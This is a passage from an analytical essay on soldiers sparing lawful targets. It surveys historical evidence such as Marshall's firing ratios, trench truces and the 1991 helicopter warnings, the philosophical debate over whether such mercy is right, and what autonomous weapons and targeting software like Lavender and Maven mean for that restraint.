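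One veteran recalled bitterly that his platoon leader had "chickened out" and let a large North Vietnamese force pass through their ambush. Glenn suggests that the lieutenant may have judged correctly that he had too few men to attack. A North Vietnamese soldier who learned of the ambush afterwards might have thought the Americans had taken pity on him.

The only moral reason for not firing in Glenn's article is conscientious objection. A medic in one platoon said he would not fire even if the enemy were about to overrun his friends. He had decided in advance not to kill anyone, whereas Lussu was willing to kill and then spared one particular man. Glenn mentions no case like Lussu's, but this is only weak evidence that such cases were uncommon. The veterans were explaining other people's behaviour, and someone who had let an enemy go might never have told them.

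The choice of weapons also affects the ratio. Marshall thought that men serving machine guns fired reliably. He reported that more than half of American infantrymen fired in Korea. Marshall's admirers credit better training, while Jordan, as Chambers summarises him, accepts the figure but attributes it to smaller squads with more automatic weapons. For example, if one machine-gunner and two riflemen fire in a squad of twelve, the ratio is 25%. If the squad is cut to nine by removing three men who don't fire, and another non-firer is given a machine gun and uses it, four of the nine are firing. The ratio rises to 44% without anyone becoming more willing to kill.

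Engen also points out that Marshall could have seen most companies after only one action. He therefore had no way of knowing whether the same men held their fire every time. If each soldier had a one-in-five chance of firing in any battle, regardless of what he did in earlier ones, about 89% would fire at least once in ten battles. Marshall's figure could therefore be right for each battle even if hardly anyone consistently refused to shoot.

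### The theory of an innate resistance

Dave Grossman, a psychologist and former US Army officer, brought Marshall's claim to a new audience with his book *On Killing*, first published in the 1990s. The book became required reading at the FBI Academy and part of the curriculum at West Point. Grossman argues that nearly everyone is born with a powerful resistance to killing another person face to face, and that most soldiers, in most circumstances, would sooner die than overcome it. He attributes most of the close killing in history to the roughly 2% of people who lack this resistance.

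Armies then learned to overcome this resistance. Grossman (2009) says in *On Killing* that new training raised the share of infantrymen who fired to 55% in Korea and to around 90 to 95% in Vietnam. He attributes the rise to desensitisation, to conditioning, and to defence mechanisms that help a soldier deny what he is doing.

In *Killing for their Country* (2008), Engen disputes the biology as well as the history. Grossman had claimed that animals almost never fight their own species to the death. Engen replies that wolves and lions kill their own kind, and that between 1974 and 1977 Jane Goodall observed one band of chimpanzees exterminating another. The 2% figure comes from research on the Second World War which found that 98% of soldiers became psychiatric casualties after 60 days of continuous combat, and that the rest tended towards aggressive, psychopathic personalities. That research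 measured how long people could endure battle and did not identify who had done the killing.

Engen also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which 65% of ordinary people were willing to give a stranger what they believed was a lethal electric shock because a man in charge told them to. He reasons that a resistance so easily overcome probably does not exist. This goes too far, because many of Milgram's subjects sweated, trembled and begged to stop while they obeyed. They seem to have felt a real resistance but obeyed anyway. The experiments are good evidence against Grossman's claim that normal people can hardly ever kill, but not good evidence that people have no reluctance at all.

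Engen thinks that whatever resistance people have to killing is ethical in origin and comes from thought and upbringing. If so, it is closer to what Walzer admired in his soldiers than an instinct would be, because a man stopped by instinct from pulling the trigger would save his enemy's life without exercising judgment or mercy. Engen also says, in the conclusion of the same article, which Small Wars Journal reprinted in 2012, that not all people can or will kill.

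People who want to keep soldiers in the decision to strike would have trouble relying on Grossman's theory. He argues that modern training removes the natural restraint that might protect the water carrier, and that the US Army had removed nearly all of it by the Vietnam War.

### The figure for Vietnam

Heller states that nearly 90% of soldiers fire when the law allows it, which is close to the rate Grossman gives for Vietnam. Reviewers and other writers often repeat the series, from 15% to 90% or more, as though one researcher had taken the same measurement in three wars. Peace Magazine's review of *On Killing* presents it that way. Grossman is more careful about the Vietnam figure, writing only that the rate "appears to have been" around that level.

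Marshall is also one early source for a very high rate in Vietnam. He conducted interviews there like his earlier ones and concluded that close to 100% of American infantrymen often joined in a firefight. In a December 1969 article, which American Rifleman has republished as *Vietnam*, he wrote that the rifleman who does not take part was "nigh as extinct as the dodo". Anyone who distrusts his figure for the Second World War has little reason to trust this one, since he produced both by much the same method.

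Glenn's survey provides independent evidence. Only nine of his 258 veterans said they had never fired at the enemy. Since men may be ashamed to admit this, he also asked what share of their comrades fired in any given engagement. Their estimates averaged about 84% for men with individual weapons, such as rifles, and about 90% for the crews of machine guns and similar weapons. The answers are survivors' memories from a single division, roughly twenty years later, and the percentages are estimates of what other people did in battle. Still, the answers make it likely that the great majority of American infantrymen in Vietnam fired when their unit was fighting.

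So a figure near 90% is probably not far wrong for that war, though it rests on recollection rather than a count. Nobody knows the rate in 1945, so we can't conclude that it had risen sixfold since then. Glenn's veterans were also describing firefights, in which an enemy was usually shooting at them. The sergeant at the stream was in no danger and could look for as long as she wanted, and a survey about firefights provides almost no evidence of what soldiers do in that situation.

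Both sides of the debate can misuse these numbers, which count the soldiers who fired and don't show how many enemies survived. A defender of human restraint might cite Marshall as evidence that soldiers naturally spare their enemies, and a critic might cite Vietnam as evidence that they don't.

### Truces in the trenches

Historians have much better evidence of restraint on the Western Front in the First World War. The sociologist Tony Ashworth studied it in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), using soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs. He was mainly interested in what British soldiers called "live and let live", unspoken understandings between opposing units that might keep a stretch of front quiet for weeks. The famous Christmas truce of 1914, by contrast, was open and brief. By Ashworth's rough estimate, some form of live and let live occurred on about a third of British divisions' tours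 in the trenches.

These understandings worked because the same units faced each other day after day and each could punish the other. If British guns shelled the road used to supply German rations, German guns would shell the British ration parties and both sides would go hungry, so each let the other's rations through. Snipers sometimes shot repeatedly at one spot on a wall to show how accurate they could be if they chose. When one side broke the peace, the other hit back, often harder, and then went quiet again.

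Soldiers also had to satisfy their headquarters, which wanted aggression, so they fired plenty of ammunition, but at predictable times and places. A gun might shell the same crossroads at the same hour every evening, and the men on the other side would know to stay away. By Marshall's measure, nearly everyone in such a unit was fighting, even though they were taking care to hurt nobody.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's research in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) to show how enemies can cooperate without trusting or liking each other. In his standard game, a side scores five points on a day when it attacks while the other holds back, three when both hold back, and one when both fight. A side that breaks a truce gains two points once, but loses two points on each later day if the enemy fights every day afterwards. Restraint is then the better policy if, on each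 day, there is at least an even chance that the two sides will face each other again the next day.

Commanders tried to end the truces with orders and punishments, but these did little because a staff officer miles behind the line could not tell whether a gunner meant to miss. Raids were more effective because the raiders could not easily fake a result. Headquarters sent small parties into the enemy's trenches at night to kill or capture soldiers, and expected prisoners or bodies. Men who had lost friends in a raid then wanted revenge, so the fighting spread. Specialist mortar crews also disrupted quiet sectors by firing a few bombs and moving on, leaving the infantry to take the return fire.

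The obvious motive for this restraint was survival. Engen writes that informal ceasefires came as much from not wanting to die for no reason as from not wanting to kill. A German fetching water in a quiet sector was safe largely because the British had to fetch water too. If they could have shot him without fear of retaliation, as the sergeant could shoot the man at the stream, many might have.

Yet self-interest may not have been the only motive. In one well-known incident, a German climbed onto his parapet after a sudden bombardment to apologise to the British opposite, and blamed the Prussian artillery. He may have been sorry, or trying to prevent a reprisal. Men who had kept a bargain for weeks could come to feel bound by it, but nobody can now tell how much they acted from that feeling and how much from the fear that led them to make the bargain.

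The soldiers' motive matters little to Shany and Shereshevsky's structural argument, and trench truces probably kept far more lawful targets alive than individual refusals like Lussu's did. The truces give less support to an argument from pity, because these soldiers were sparing men who could hurt them, and mercy is easier to recognise when the enemy has nothing to offer in return.

### The helicopter crews of 1991

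In the 1991 Gulf War, some British Army helicopter pilots circled over Iraqi tanks before firing, to warn the crews and give them time to get away. The Iraqis had nothing to offer them in return. *Battlefield Mercy*, by Renic, takes the story from Jonathan Glover's book *Humanity*, which also quotes one of the pilots. "We had total superiority, but we didn't use it," he said, explaining that this let them feel at peace with themselves.

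The law did not require this warning. Additional Protocol I calls for advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, but these were soldiers in tanks. They would have remained lawful targets while they ran, unless they surrendered.

Fear of reprisal can't explain what the pilots did, and the warning may even have given the Iraqis a moment to shoot at them. Even if the pilots acted for their own peace of mind, killing the crews would have troubled them only because they already cared about those men's lives, which is what most people mean by mercy. Their mercy required fairly little sacrifice, though. The British still destroyed the tanks, which was the purpose of the mission, and men who had lost their tank were much less dangerous. Lussu gave up his objective altogether when he lowered his rifle. The helicopter crews came closer to the machine Canning imagined, which would attack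 weapons and leave their owners alive.

This story also comes from a single pilot. We don't know how many crews gave such warnings, or how many Iraqis escaped because of them. Such warnings were not the general practice in that war. Renic contrasts this case with the "Highway of Death", where Western forces, again with total superiority, bombarded retreating Iraqi troops for ten hours. By his account, they killed 400 fighters and lost nobody.

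### Soldiers who wanted to kill

Other soldiers have killed willingly, and some have enjoyed it. The historian Joanna Bourke argues in *An Intimate History of Killing* (1999) that killing is central to what men do in war, and that many of them found it exciting and satisfying. She draws on the letters, diaries and memoirs of British, American and Australian servicemen in the two world wars and Vietnam. Renic cites her on soldiers who compared killing to sex.

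Another former soldier whom Renic quotes had expected to find all killing frightening and unpleasant, but learned that his real objection was to shooting someone at close range. He found killing many people as part of a group exciting and even fun. Lussu similarly distinguished between making war and killing a man. If this is common, soldiers may show restraint mostly in the rare moments when they are looking at one person, and very little in ordinary battle.

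Soldiers did not always spare even a man who was alone. In *Soldaten* (2011), the historian Sönke Neitzel and the social psychologist Harald Welzer analyse conversations that the British and Americans secretly recorded among German prisoners during the Second World War. In one from 1940, a Luftwaffe lieutenant said that he had disliked bombing a Polish town at first but was enjoying himself within days. He said that he and his comrades used to chase single soldiers across the fields with machine-gun fire before breakfast, for fun. Those soldiers were very like the lone man whom Orwell watched running along the parapet.

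Neitzel and Welzer explain the prisoners' violence mainly by what the men around them treated as normal, and do not think the prisoners were unusually cruel. Many of the prisoners spoke of killing as a job. The recordings have a great advantage over memoirs because the speakers didn't know anyone outside the room was listening. But a prisoner who wanted to impress the other servicemen in his cell would have been more likely to boast about enemies he had killed than about any he had let go.

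The same soldier can be merciful at one moment and eager to kill at another. Renic retells a story from *Storm of Steel*, the First World War memoir of the German officer Ernst Jünger. Jünger was about to kill a panicked enemy when the man held out a photograph of himself with his family, and Jünger let him live. In the same memoir, Jünger describes being overcome by a desire to kill. It is also unclear whether the man he spared was a lawful target. He reached for a photograph instead of a weapon, so he may have been trying to surrender, in which case the law already protected him.

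### What the record leaves out

Most of the famous cases of restraint come from people who wrote for a living or became known for their books, including Orwell, Graves, Lussu and Jünger. Walzer chose his five stories because they raised a moral problem well, and later philosophers have kept using them. Such stories survive because they are surprising and usually reflect well on the teller. Soldiers have less reason to describe routine killings. Readers who learn about war mainly from these books are likely to overestimate how often soldiers spare their enemies.

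But soldiers also have strong reasons to keep quiet about mercy. Renic notes that under American military law, someone who wilfully fails to do his utmost to engage the enemy may face the death penalty. A soldier's friends might blame him if they thought the man he spared had gone on to shoot one of them. Other acts of restraint may have seemed too trivial to record, and Orwell thought incidents like his happened all the time. The man who was spared often could not report it either, because, like Lussu's Austrian, he never knew anyone had aimed at him.

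These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger. The evidence does show that some soldiers hold back more than the law requires, since the cases of Lussu and the helicopter pilots are hard to explain in any other way. But infantrymen don't normally do this in a firefight, because the main support for that idea was Marshall's claim, which has been discredited. Self-interested restraint was common for long periods on parts of the Western Front, but it depended on static lines and an enemy who could retaliate.

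The range between those extremes is wide. If 10,000 soldiers each had ten clear and lawful shots in a year, they would spare 100 people by refusing one shot in a thousand and 5,000 by refusing one in twenty. The historical record is compatible with either rate, so Heller has not shown that mercy is too rare to matter, nor have his opponents shown that it saves many lives.

A survey like Glenn's could narrow the range. He asked veterans whether they had fired and why other men had not. An anonymous survey could ask a similar group how many times they had an enemy in their sights and chose not to shoot, although they were allowed to kill him, and what stopped them. The answers would depend on memory and honesty, but they would at least be about the people who were spared.

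## Whether sparing a lawful target is right

One morning in the Second World War, a man in German uniform wandered across the line of fire of some British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy. He seemed to have forgotten the war. A soldier named Viner asked Raleigh Trevelyan, who later published a diary of the battle, whether to "bump him off". Trevelyan had to decide quickly, and told Viner to scare the man away instead. Sergeant Chesteron objected that they should have killed the German, who would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were.

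This is one of the five stories Walzer collected, and he thinks Trevelyan recognised a fellow creature. Heller sides with the sergeant. In his view, the law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants at any time because those combatants have "both the right and the ability to shoot back". The German enjoying the sunrise was trained to kill, and Heller says the man would later do so if he lived.

### The risk to other people

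If the German army learned where the trench was, it could shell the position that afternoon and kill several of the men inside. This risk came partly from the way the soldiers spared him. If they had kept quiet, he might have walked past without noticing them, but by scaring him off they revealed that someone was there. They could have kept him from reporting anything by taking him prisoner, though someone would have had to leave the trench to do it. Chesteron could therefore have been right to complain even if it was right to let the man live.

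Heller's objection is more general, because any enemy who survives may kill someone later. Suppose two armies of 100,000 fight a war in which each kills 20,000 of the other's soldiers. On average, a soldier kills 0.2 people during the whole war, and fewer in the part that remains. If his army also kills 50,000 civilians, the average for the whole war rises to 0.7. If every life counts equally, sparing an average enemy therefore saves more lives than killing him, unless his survival helps to prolong the war.

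Few people think a soldier must count every life equally. Trevelyan owed more to his own men than to a German, and if each of their lives counted for more than five of the enemy's, the first calculation could give the opposite result. Soldiers also differ widely from the average, since a cook may kill nobody and a man who directs artillery may kill dozens. Heller suggests that the German at Anzio could have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews, but the German could also have surrendered the next day. Heller admits that soldiers cannot know what a spared enemy will do, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that this one would kill.

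The people who bear the risk of sparing a lawful target have usually not agreed to it. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) gives an example from the end of the American Civil War. As the Confederates evacuated Richmond, the Union general Ulysses Grant saw their army escaping across a bridge. He did not bring up his artillery, because he "had not the heart" to fire on so many defeated men and hoped to capture them soon. Over the next week, his soldiers had to fight the units he had spared in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant worried throughout that the Confederates would escape and become a guerrilla force.

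Zając thinks mercy almost always does at least as much harm as Grant's did. Grant at least understood the strategic situation and had the legal authority to put his men at greater risk, whereas a private has neither. Zając concludes that when ordinary soldiers in a just war spare enemies, they probably do more harm than good on average. He gives no figures for this, and mercy can do much less harm. For example, the British helicopter crews who warned Iraqi tank crews in 1991 still destroyed the tanks.

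His point about authority is stronger. Viner asked Trevelyan before acting, which was sensible because everyone in the trench shared the danger. The sergeant who turned her drone away from the water carrier asked nobody, so the soldiers he might shoot at that afternoon had no say.

### A duty to the enemy and a duty to fight

Renic tries to explain how mercy can be admirable when soldiers have a duty to fight. He starts from the essay "Saints and Heroes", in which J. O. Urmson argued that philosophers were wrong to classify every act as required, permitted or forbidden, because some acts have moral value although nobody could demand them. Renic counts battlefield mercy as one of these supererogatory acts, because a soldier who spares a lawful target gives the enemy more than law or morality requires.

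The same soldier may be failing his own side. Renic quotes British doctrine that soldiers have a "legal right and duty to fight and if necessary kill". He also cites the US military code, which requires soldiers to do their utmost to "encounter, engage, capture, or destroy" enemy troops. His description of a duty to injure and kill the enemy "whenever possible" goes further than either text, because the British doctrine includes the words "if necessary" and the American code lists capture as well as destruction. Still, a soldier who lets an enemy walk away out of pity has probably done less than his utmost.

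Some philosophers hold that an act cannot be supererogatory, or good beyond what morality requires, if it involves neglecting a duty. Renic answers with an example from Frances Kamm. A woman on her way to a lunch appointment comes across a car crash and offers one of her kidneys to the victim. She misses the lunch, which she had a duty to attend, but her act is still supererogatory. Kamm concludes that a person can permissibly fail to do her duty as a foreseen result of performing a supererogatory act.

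The example shows that this is possible, but failing to fire may get someone killed, which is far more serious than missing a lunch. Trevelyan also put the whole trench at risk, including a sergeant who objected, while the woman gives up her own kidney. A closer case would be a surgeon who donated a kidney on the morning she was due to operate on someone else. Whether we admired her would depend on how urgently her patient needed the operation.

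Renic seems to accept this, because he says that the moral worth of sparing the enemy must outweigh that of the neglected duty, which he thinks is possible only when the target poses no immediate physical threat. In his view, sparing an enemy is obligatory if he has surrendered or is otherwise hors de combat, and unjust if he poses an imminent and significant danger. Mercy can be supererogatory only towards people between these extremes, who are vulnerable but whom the law does not protect. Renic writes that killing such a person "remains a right but loses its urgency as a moral obligation".

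The man at the stream and the German at Anzio fit this description. But Chesteron was worried about what the German would do after he got home, and a test of immediate threat does not address that. Renic acknowledges that vulnerable enemies rarely stay vulnerable and that soldiers must weigh the danger they may pose later, but he does not say how much weight to give it. His condition therefore rules out some acts of mercy without showing that the rest are right.

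Renic also departs from the condition in one of his own examples. A young American in Afghanistan shot a child who was firing an assault rifle at him and his fellow Marines. Renic says that mercy would have been an act of supererogation. Under his condition, however, holding fire should have been unjust, because the child was an immediate threat to several people. If mercy would have been admirable, it was probably because the child was innocent.

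### Enemies who have done no wrong

Innocence matters much more to Walzer's revisionist critics. Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides are morally equal. Lazar (2017) explains in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* that, on this view, soldiers fight permissibly if they target only combatants and keep the harm to civilians proportionate, whatever their side is fighting for. Jeff McMahan and other revisionists argue that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no moral right to kill the people defending themselves against it. According to a review in Commonweal, McMahan's thesis is that orthodox just war theory is too permissive.

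On this view, mercy can be optional for one side and a duty for the other. Trevelyan was fighting Nazi Germany and had a moral right to shoot, but a German soldier who held his fire when he saw Trevelyan would only have avoided doing wrong. The case of the water carrier depends on which state was the aggressor. If it was the sergeant's state, she had no right to kill the water carrier, and if it was his, her mercy endangered people who had done nothing wrong.

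Soldiers fighting for a just cause may also face enemies who carry little or no blame. Zając thinks there are moral reasons to spare conscripts, and that these reasons are stronger the more the conscripts' state has coerced them. But he follows McMahan in treating coercion as at best an excuse, and he points out that the comrades who would bear the risk of sparing them are innocent too. He regards child soldiers as wholly innocent, along with people whom a regime forces to fight by threatening to kill them and their families. He puts most North Korean troops in that group.

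A soldier facing a child armed with a rifle may have to weigh one innocent life against another. If a robot faces the child, no friendly life is at stake, so Zając thinks its owner can do far more to capture him. The duty of restraint could therefore be stricter for a machine than for a soldier in the same place.

Revisionist advice is hard to follow because most soldiers believe their own side is in the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most revisionists would leave the law largely as it is, for pragmatic reasons, but think individuals should follow their conscience when law and morality conflict. This is a reason to keep soldiers who can refuse to fire, and it does not depend on pity, because a government that starts an unjust war will not program its weapons not to fire. Zając accepts that weapons that always obey would remove one barrier to such wars, though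 he treats this as an argument about consequences, not dignity.

### Mercy given widely, and given unevenly

Leveringhaus believes mercy is unlikely to stop an army from functioning, though he would not recommend it towards a genocidal militia about to commit a massacre. Heller replies that mercy is harmless to an army only while it is rare. If enough soldiers refuse to kill lawful targets, their side will lose. That would be good if they were the aggressors and terrible if they were defending their country.

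This argument limits how common mercy can be, but it doesn't show that any particular act of mercy is wrong. A country would go hungry if everyone became a teacher, but that doesn't make it wrong to become one. If mercy is as rare as Heller believes, it is unlikely to cause anyone to lose a war. An army that trained its soldiers to spare people routinely would run a greater risk of losing, but Renic does not recommend that.

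Renic does want armies to cultivate the empathy and self-reflection that lead to mercy, because he thinks these qualities also help soldiers obey the law. He cites allegations that Australian special forces in Afghanistan executed a bound man by kicking him off a cliff and kept a list of their kills on a barracks door. The soldiers were highly trained and presumably knew the law. Renic thinks that, if the allegations are true, they lacked a code of honour.

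Zając agrees that people who show mercy to armed enemies also tend to treat prisoners and civilians decently, and he thinks this largely explains why we admire mercy. But a machine could treat prisoners correctly without pitying anyone, so he argues that when we compare soldiers with machines, we should judge the value of mercy separately from the value of decent treatment. Some of what makes a merciful soldier valuable would then be irrelevant to the design of a weapon.

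Mercy also depends on luck. Lussu's Austrian happened to light a cigarette, and the Frenchman whom Jünger spared happened to be carrying a family photograph. Soldiers without a cigarette or a photograph had just as much to lose. Renic admits that mercy often conflicts with equal justice. He also cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's warning that empathy can lead to cruelty, as when interrogators use it to find a prisoner's weak points.

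If nobody is entitled to mercy, sparing one man does not obviously wrong another who is killed, just as giving money to one beggar does not wrong the next. This argument is reasonable when the difference is due to chance, but much less convincing when soldiers spare people who resemble them. If soldiers regularly spared enemies of their own race and shot the rest, that would be discrimination even though none of the dead had a claim to mercy. Renic compares battlefield mercy to leniency in sentencing, which can correct a rule that would punish someone too harshly. But no one records the shots that soldiers choose not to take, so others can't check them for bias as they can with court records.

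Zając's central claim is that nobody has a right to mercy. Under the law of war, a soldier has a right not to suffer a needless or needlessly cruel death, and a right to protection once he surrenders, so a machine that lawfully kills him before he surrenders denies him nothing he was owed. Renic could agree with this, since supererogatory acts are by definition acts that nobody can demand. But losing something that nobody was owed can still be a serious loss. No one has a right to a stranger's kidney, for example, but people would die if a law prevented strangers from donating them.

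So Zając has a good reply to those who say that a lawful machine wrongs its victims, but he needs a separate argument to show that the world would be no worse without mercy. He expects the lives that machines save to outweigh the loss of mercy. He also predicts that armies would stop sending conscripts and children against such machines, much as the machine gun ended cavalry charges. The machine gun is a poor precedent, because armies kept sending infantry against it throughout the four years of the First World War.

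### Making restraint a legal duty

Lawyers have tried to give some of these people the protection that Zając says they lack. The code that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in the American Civil War told soldiers not to fire on outposts, sentinels and pickets "except to drive them in" or when ordered to. Trevelyan did much the same at Anzio. Yet Renic quotes Lieber as saying that it was his duty to injure his enemy as seriously as he could to obtain his end. Walzer thinks such limits are unstable because they favour the larger and better equipped army, so the weaker side refuses to accept them.

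A modern attempt is Section IX of the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which recommends using no more force than a legitimate military purpose requires. Under this recommendation, Trevelyan's men could have shot the German if seizing him meant crossing open ground under enemy guns, but not if they could have taken him without danger to themselves. Nils Melzer, a legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote the guide after meetings with more than 40 legal experts. Some of them wanted their names removed from the final report, and the ICRC published it without any names.

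Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, argues that treaty law already contains restraints of this kind because states agreed to important limits on deadly force when they negotiated the modern treaties. In certain narrow circumstances, he concludes, soldiers should capture an enemy instead of wounding him, or wound him instead of killing him, if that would put him out of action just as well. He therefore rejects the view that soldiers may use lethal force against an enemy wherever they find him until he offers to surrender.

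W. Hays Parks, a former US Defense Department lawyer who had taken part in the ICRC's meetings, rejected Section IX completely in a 2010 article whose title called it "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". The ICRC had asked the experts when civilians lose their protection, and Parks thought their task did not include how much force soldiers may then use. He also objected that the section applied a police standard to war, since police officers are expected to use the least force necessary.

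Even if Parks was wrong, these rules would cover only some acts of mercy by soldiers. They resemble the moral condition described in *Proportionality and Necessity* (Hurka, 2008), which forbids harm when less harmful means would bring the same benefit. Soldiers who show mercy often give up some of the benefit, as happened at the stream, and neither Goodman's rule nor Section IX would have required that.

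### What a standard for machines could require

Engineers could at least build a duty to avoid unnecessary killing into a machine. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood accepts for the sake of argument everything that supporters of autonomous weapons claim for them. If a robot aims better than any soldier and can take greater risks, it could usually put an enemy out of action by shooting him in the leg, so killing him would be unnecessary. Article 35 of Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and Wood infers that states may not design such robots to kill. If a situation required a killing, the robot could ask a person for permission.

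Wood concedes that this argument would fail if lethal machines had a real military advantage, and they may well have one. A man with a leg wound can often still fire a rifle, and a drone that drops explosives cannot aim at his knee. But a state could test whether a weapon met the standard. Wood mentions a proposal, made in a report commissioned by the ICRC, that states did not adopt. It would treat a weapon as causing superfluous injury if field mortality exceeded 25% or hospital mortality exceeded 5%.

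Testers could also check whether a machine complies with a duty to capture. They could stage encounters in which it could safely disarm or detain an enemy soldier, and count how often it killed him instead. If the law contained such a duty, each of those killings would be unlawful and would count against the machine under an outcome standard.

Testers can't measure whether a machine complies with a permission to be merciful, because it would comply whether it spared every lawful target or none. To get the result they wanted, engineers would have to turn the permission into instructions, such as holding fire on anyone carrying water in both hands. Every drone on the front might then follow the same instruction, which would make Heller's worry about mercy on a large scale a practical one. Enemy soldiers might also learn to carry water cans to avoid being attacked.

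Zając thinks that commanders could still show mercy through the rules of engagement they give to machines, for instance by ordering special treatment for child soldiers, whom a machine might recognise partly by their height. Such orders could protect many people in groups that a commander had thought of in advance. But Renic values mercy partly because even good rules sometimes expose harmless enemies to death for no good reason, and an instruction to spare water carriers would not protect a man who had stopped to pull up his trousers.

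## Whether restraint survives remote war and machine recommendations

Requiring a person to approve each strike would help someone like the man Orwell saw holding up his trousers only if the person approving it can still notice him and let him go. Orwell was in a ditch near the enemy trench. Today the person who approves a strike may be watching video from another country or reading a name on a list that software has produced. That person can still refuse, but distance, pressure and habit may make this unlikely.

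### Drone crews

Some critics of armed drones feared that crews would develop a "Playstation" mentality and kill casually, as if the people on their screens were not real. Renic thinks the evidence suggests closer to the opposite. A drone's camera can show its crew a great deal of the person they are about to kill, which the scholar John Williams calls "distant intimacy". Many crews also go home at the end of a shift. Jeff Bright, a retired operator, recalled that minutes after dropping bombs he would get a text asking him to pick up some milk. Renic argues that soldiers feel more inclined to mercy when the barrier between war and ordinary life breaks down, as it does for these crews every day.

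Drone crews often kill people who threaten nobody at that moment. Brandon Bryant, who operated American Predator drones, described waiting for a group of men to settle down in bed and then killing them in their sleep. He called it "cowardly murder". A British Reaper operator destroyed a truck while trying to kill two suspected members of Islamic State. The men soon came back to look at the wreck, and the operator felt sorry for them because his own father used to take him for drives in trucks. As the next missile came in, one of the men threw himself on top of the other. Both died, and the operator came to believe that they were father and son.

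Renic quotes an Air Force colonel, Hernando Ortega, who said that familiarity with a target might make it "a little difficult to pull the trigger". But Renic acknowledges that the crews in his examples all fired anyway.

Renic's examples are a poor guide to how often crews hold back. He chose them to show that lawful killing can injure a soldier's conscience, so he needed people troubled by killings they had carried out, not operators who had spared someone. The Ukrainian pilots who hesitated over Ruslan Anitin and then guided him to their lines show that a remote crew can let an enemy live, although he was trying to surrender.

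According to Renic, operators have a right to refuse a request to kill a target. But once someone has authorised the strike, commanders at headquarters and troops on the ground press the crew to fire. The troops may have a fair complaint about a refusal. If a patrol asks for a strike on three armed men behind a wall, and the operator declines because he has been watching one of them play with a dog, the patrol has to deal with all three.

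Operators consistently report pride and moral satisfaction when they protect troops on the ground. Renic asks whether they feel differently about the planned killing of a particular person, and leaves the question open. They might hesitate more, since no comrades are in immediate danger, but refusing would mean contradicting everyone who had approved the operation. The sergeant at the stream was under neither pressure, because she had authority to fire and nobody was asking her to use it.

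### Lavender, Gospel and Maven

A drone operator usually sees the person he may kill, but an officer who approves a recommendation from a decision-support system may see only what the software displays about that person.

Israel's use of such systems in Gaza is the most disputed example. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the Israeli military used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. People still decide whether to attack, so these are not autonomous weapons. For Gospel, *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes a team of operators, lawyers and other decision makers.

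It is much less clear how carefully those people decided. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, repeats a claim by the Israeli magazine +972 that they gave rubber-stamp approval within a few seconds. The reports that Güneysu cites put the usual time at about 20 seconds. Kahn and her colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. But they say this in a footnote without examining the competing evidence, so it does not settle the matter.

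Both accounts could be partly true. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence gets a longer list of targets, and unless he assigns more people to check it, each name gets less time. His policy, rather than the software, would then cause the hurry, but the danger to a man on the list would be the same.

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 in an hour. Mercy doesn't always take much longer. The sergeant spared the water carrier in half a minute, but she was looking at him and had no doubt that he was a soldier. An officer working from a name and a location has to spend his 20 seconds deciding whether the software has found the right person, which leaves no time to consider sparing that person.

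The number of deaths in Gaza is not a measure of how carefully officers checked recommended targets. Shany and Shereshevsky list several possible causes of the high civilian toll that are unrelated to software, including anger, a desire for revenge, loose interpretations of the law, and fighters who based themselves among civilians. They also list causes that involve software, such as its limited accuracy and the speed at which it finds targets. They do not estimate how much each cause contributed.

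The United States used similar software on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American command for the region reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before that war, twenty people using Maven in the army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff.

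That is a remarkable reduction in staff, but it also removes about 99 of every 100 people who might have noticed a problem. Few of the two thousand could have stopped a strike on their own authority, but any of them might have raised a doubt with someone who could. The figures on speed and staffing don't include how often an officer using Maven rejected a target, or why.

### Too much trust and too little

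Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead to errors of omission, such as overlooking a family near the target because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a farmer because the software marked him as a fighter. Shany and Shereshevsky imagine a case in which software reports a weapons cache in a residential building and lists the absence of civilians as certain. A commander in the middle of heavy fighting is unlikely to question that report.

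People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, or undertrust, and it can persist even when people have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. When the USS Vincennes attacked the Iranian airliner, Heller notes, the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew ignored this. Kahn and colleagues go further and say that Aegis had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft. Heller also mentions the USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its captain refused to trust a new navigation system he found glitchy.

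These concepts don't describe restraint beyond the law well. Suppose software correctly identifies the water carrier as an enemy soldier and recommends a strike, and the sergeant says no. A researcher who saw only her answer might record a case of algorithm aversion, since she rejected accurate advice. But she doesn't distrust the software, and she agrees that the man is an enemy soldier. If she had approved the strike without a thought, the researcher would have recorded no error. An army could therefore train its officers to trust machines exactly as much as the machines' accuracy warrants, and still have officers who never spare anyone.

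This limits Heller's (2025) reply to the legal scholar Marta Bo in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Bo argued that armies mostly combine people with machines, and that the speed of machine recommendations may lead people to break the law. Heller accepts that automation bias is real and powerful, but says it is a problem only if the recommendations are inaccurate. If they are accurate, he thinks the person is more likely to cause trouble by rejecting them. He concludes that we want people in the loop only when we can't trust autonomous weapons.

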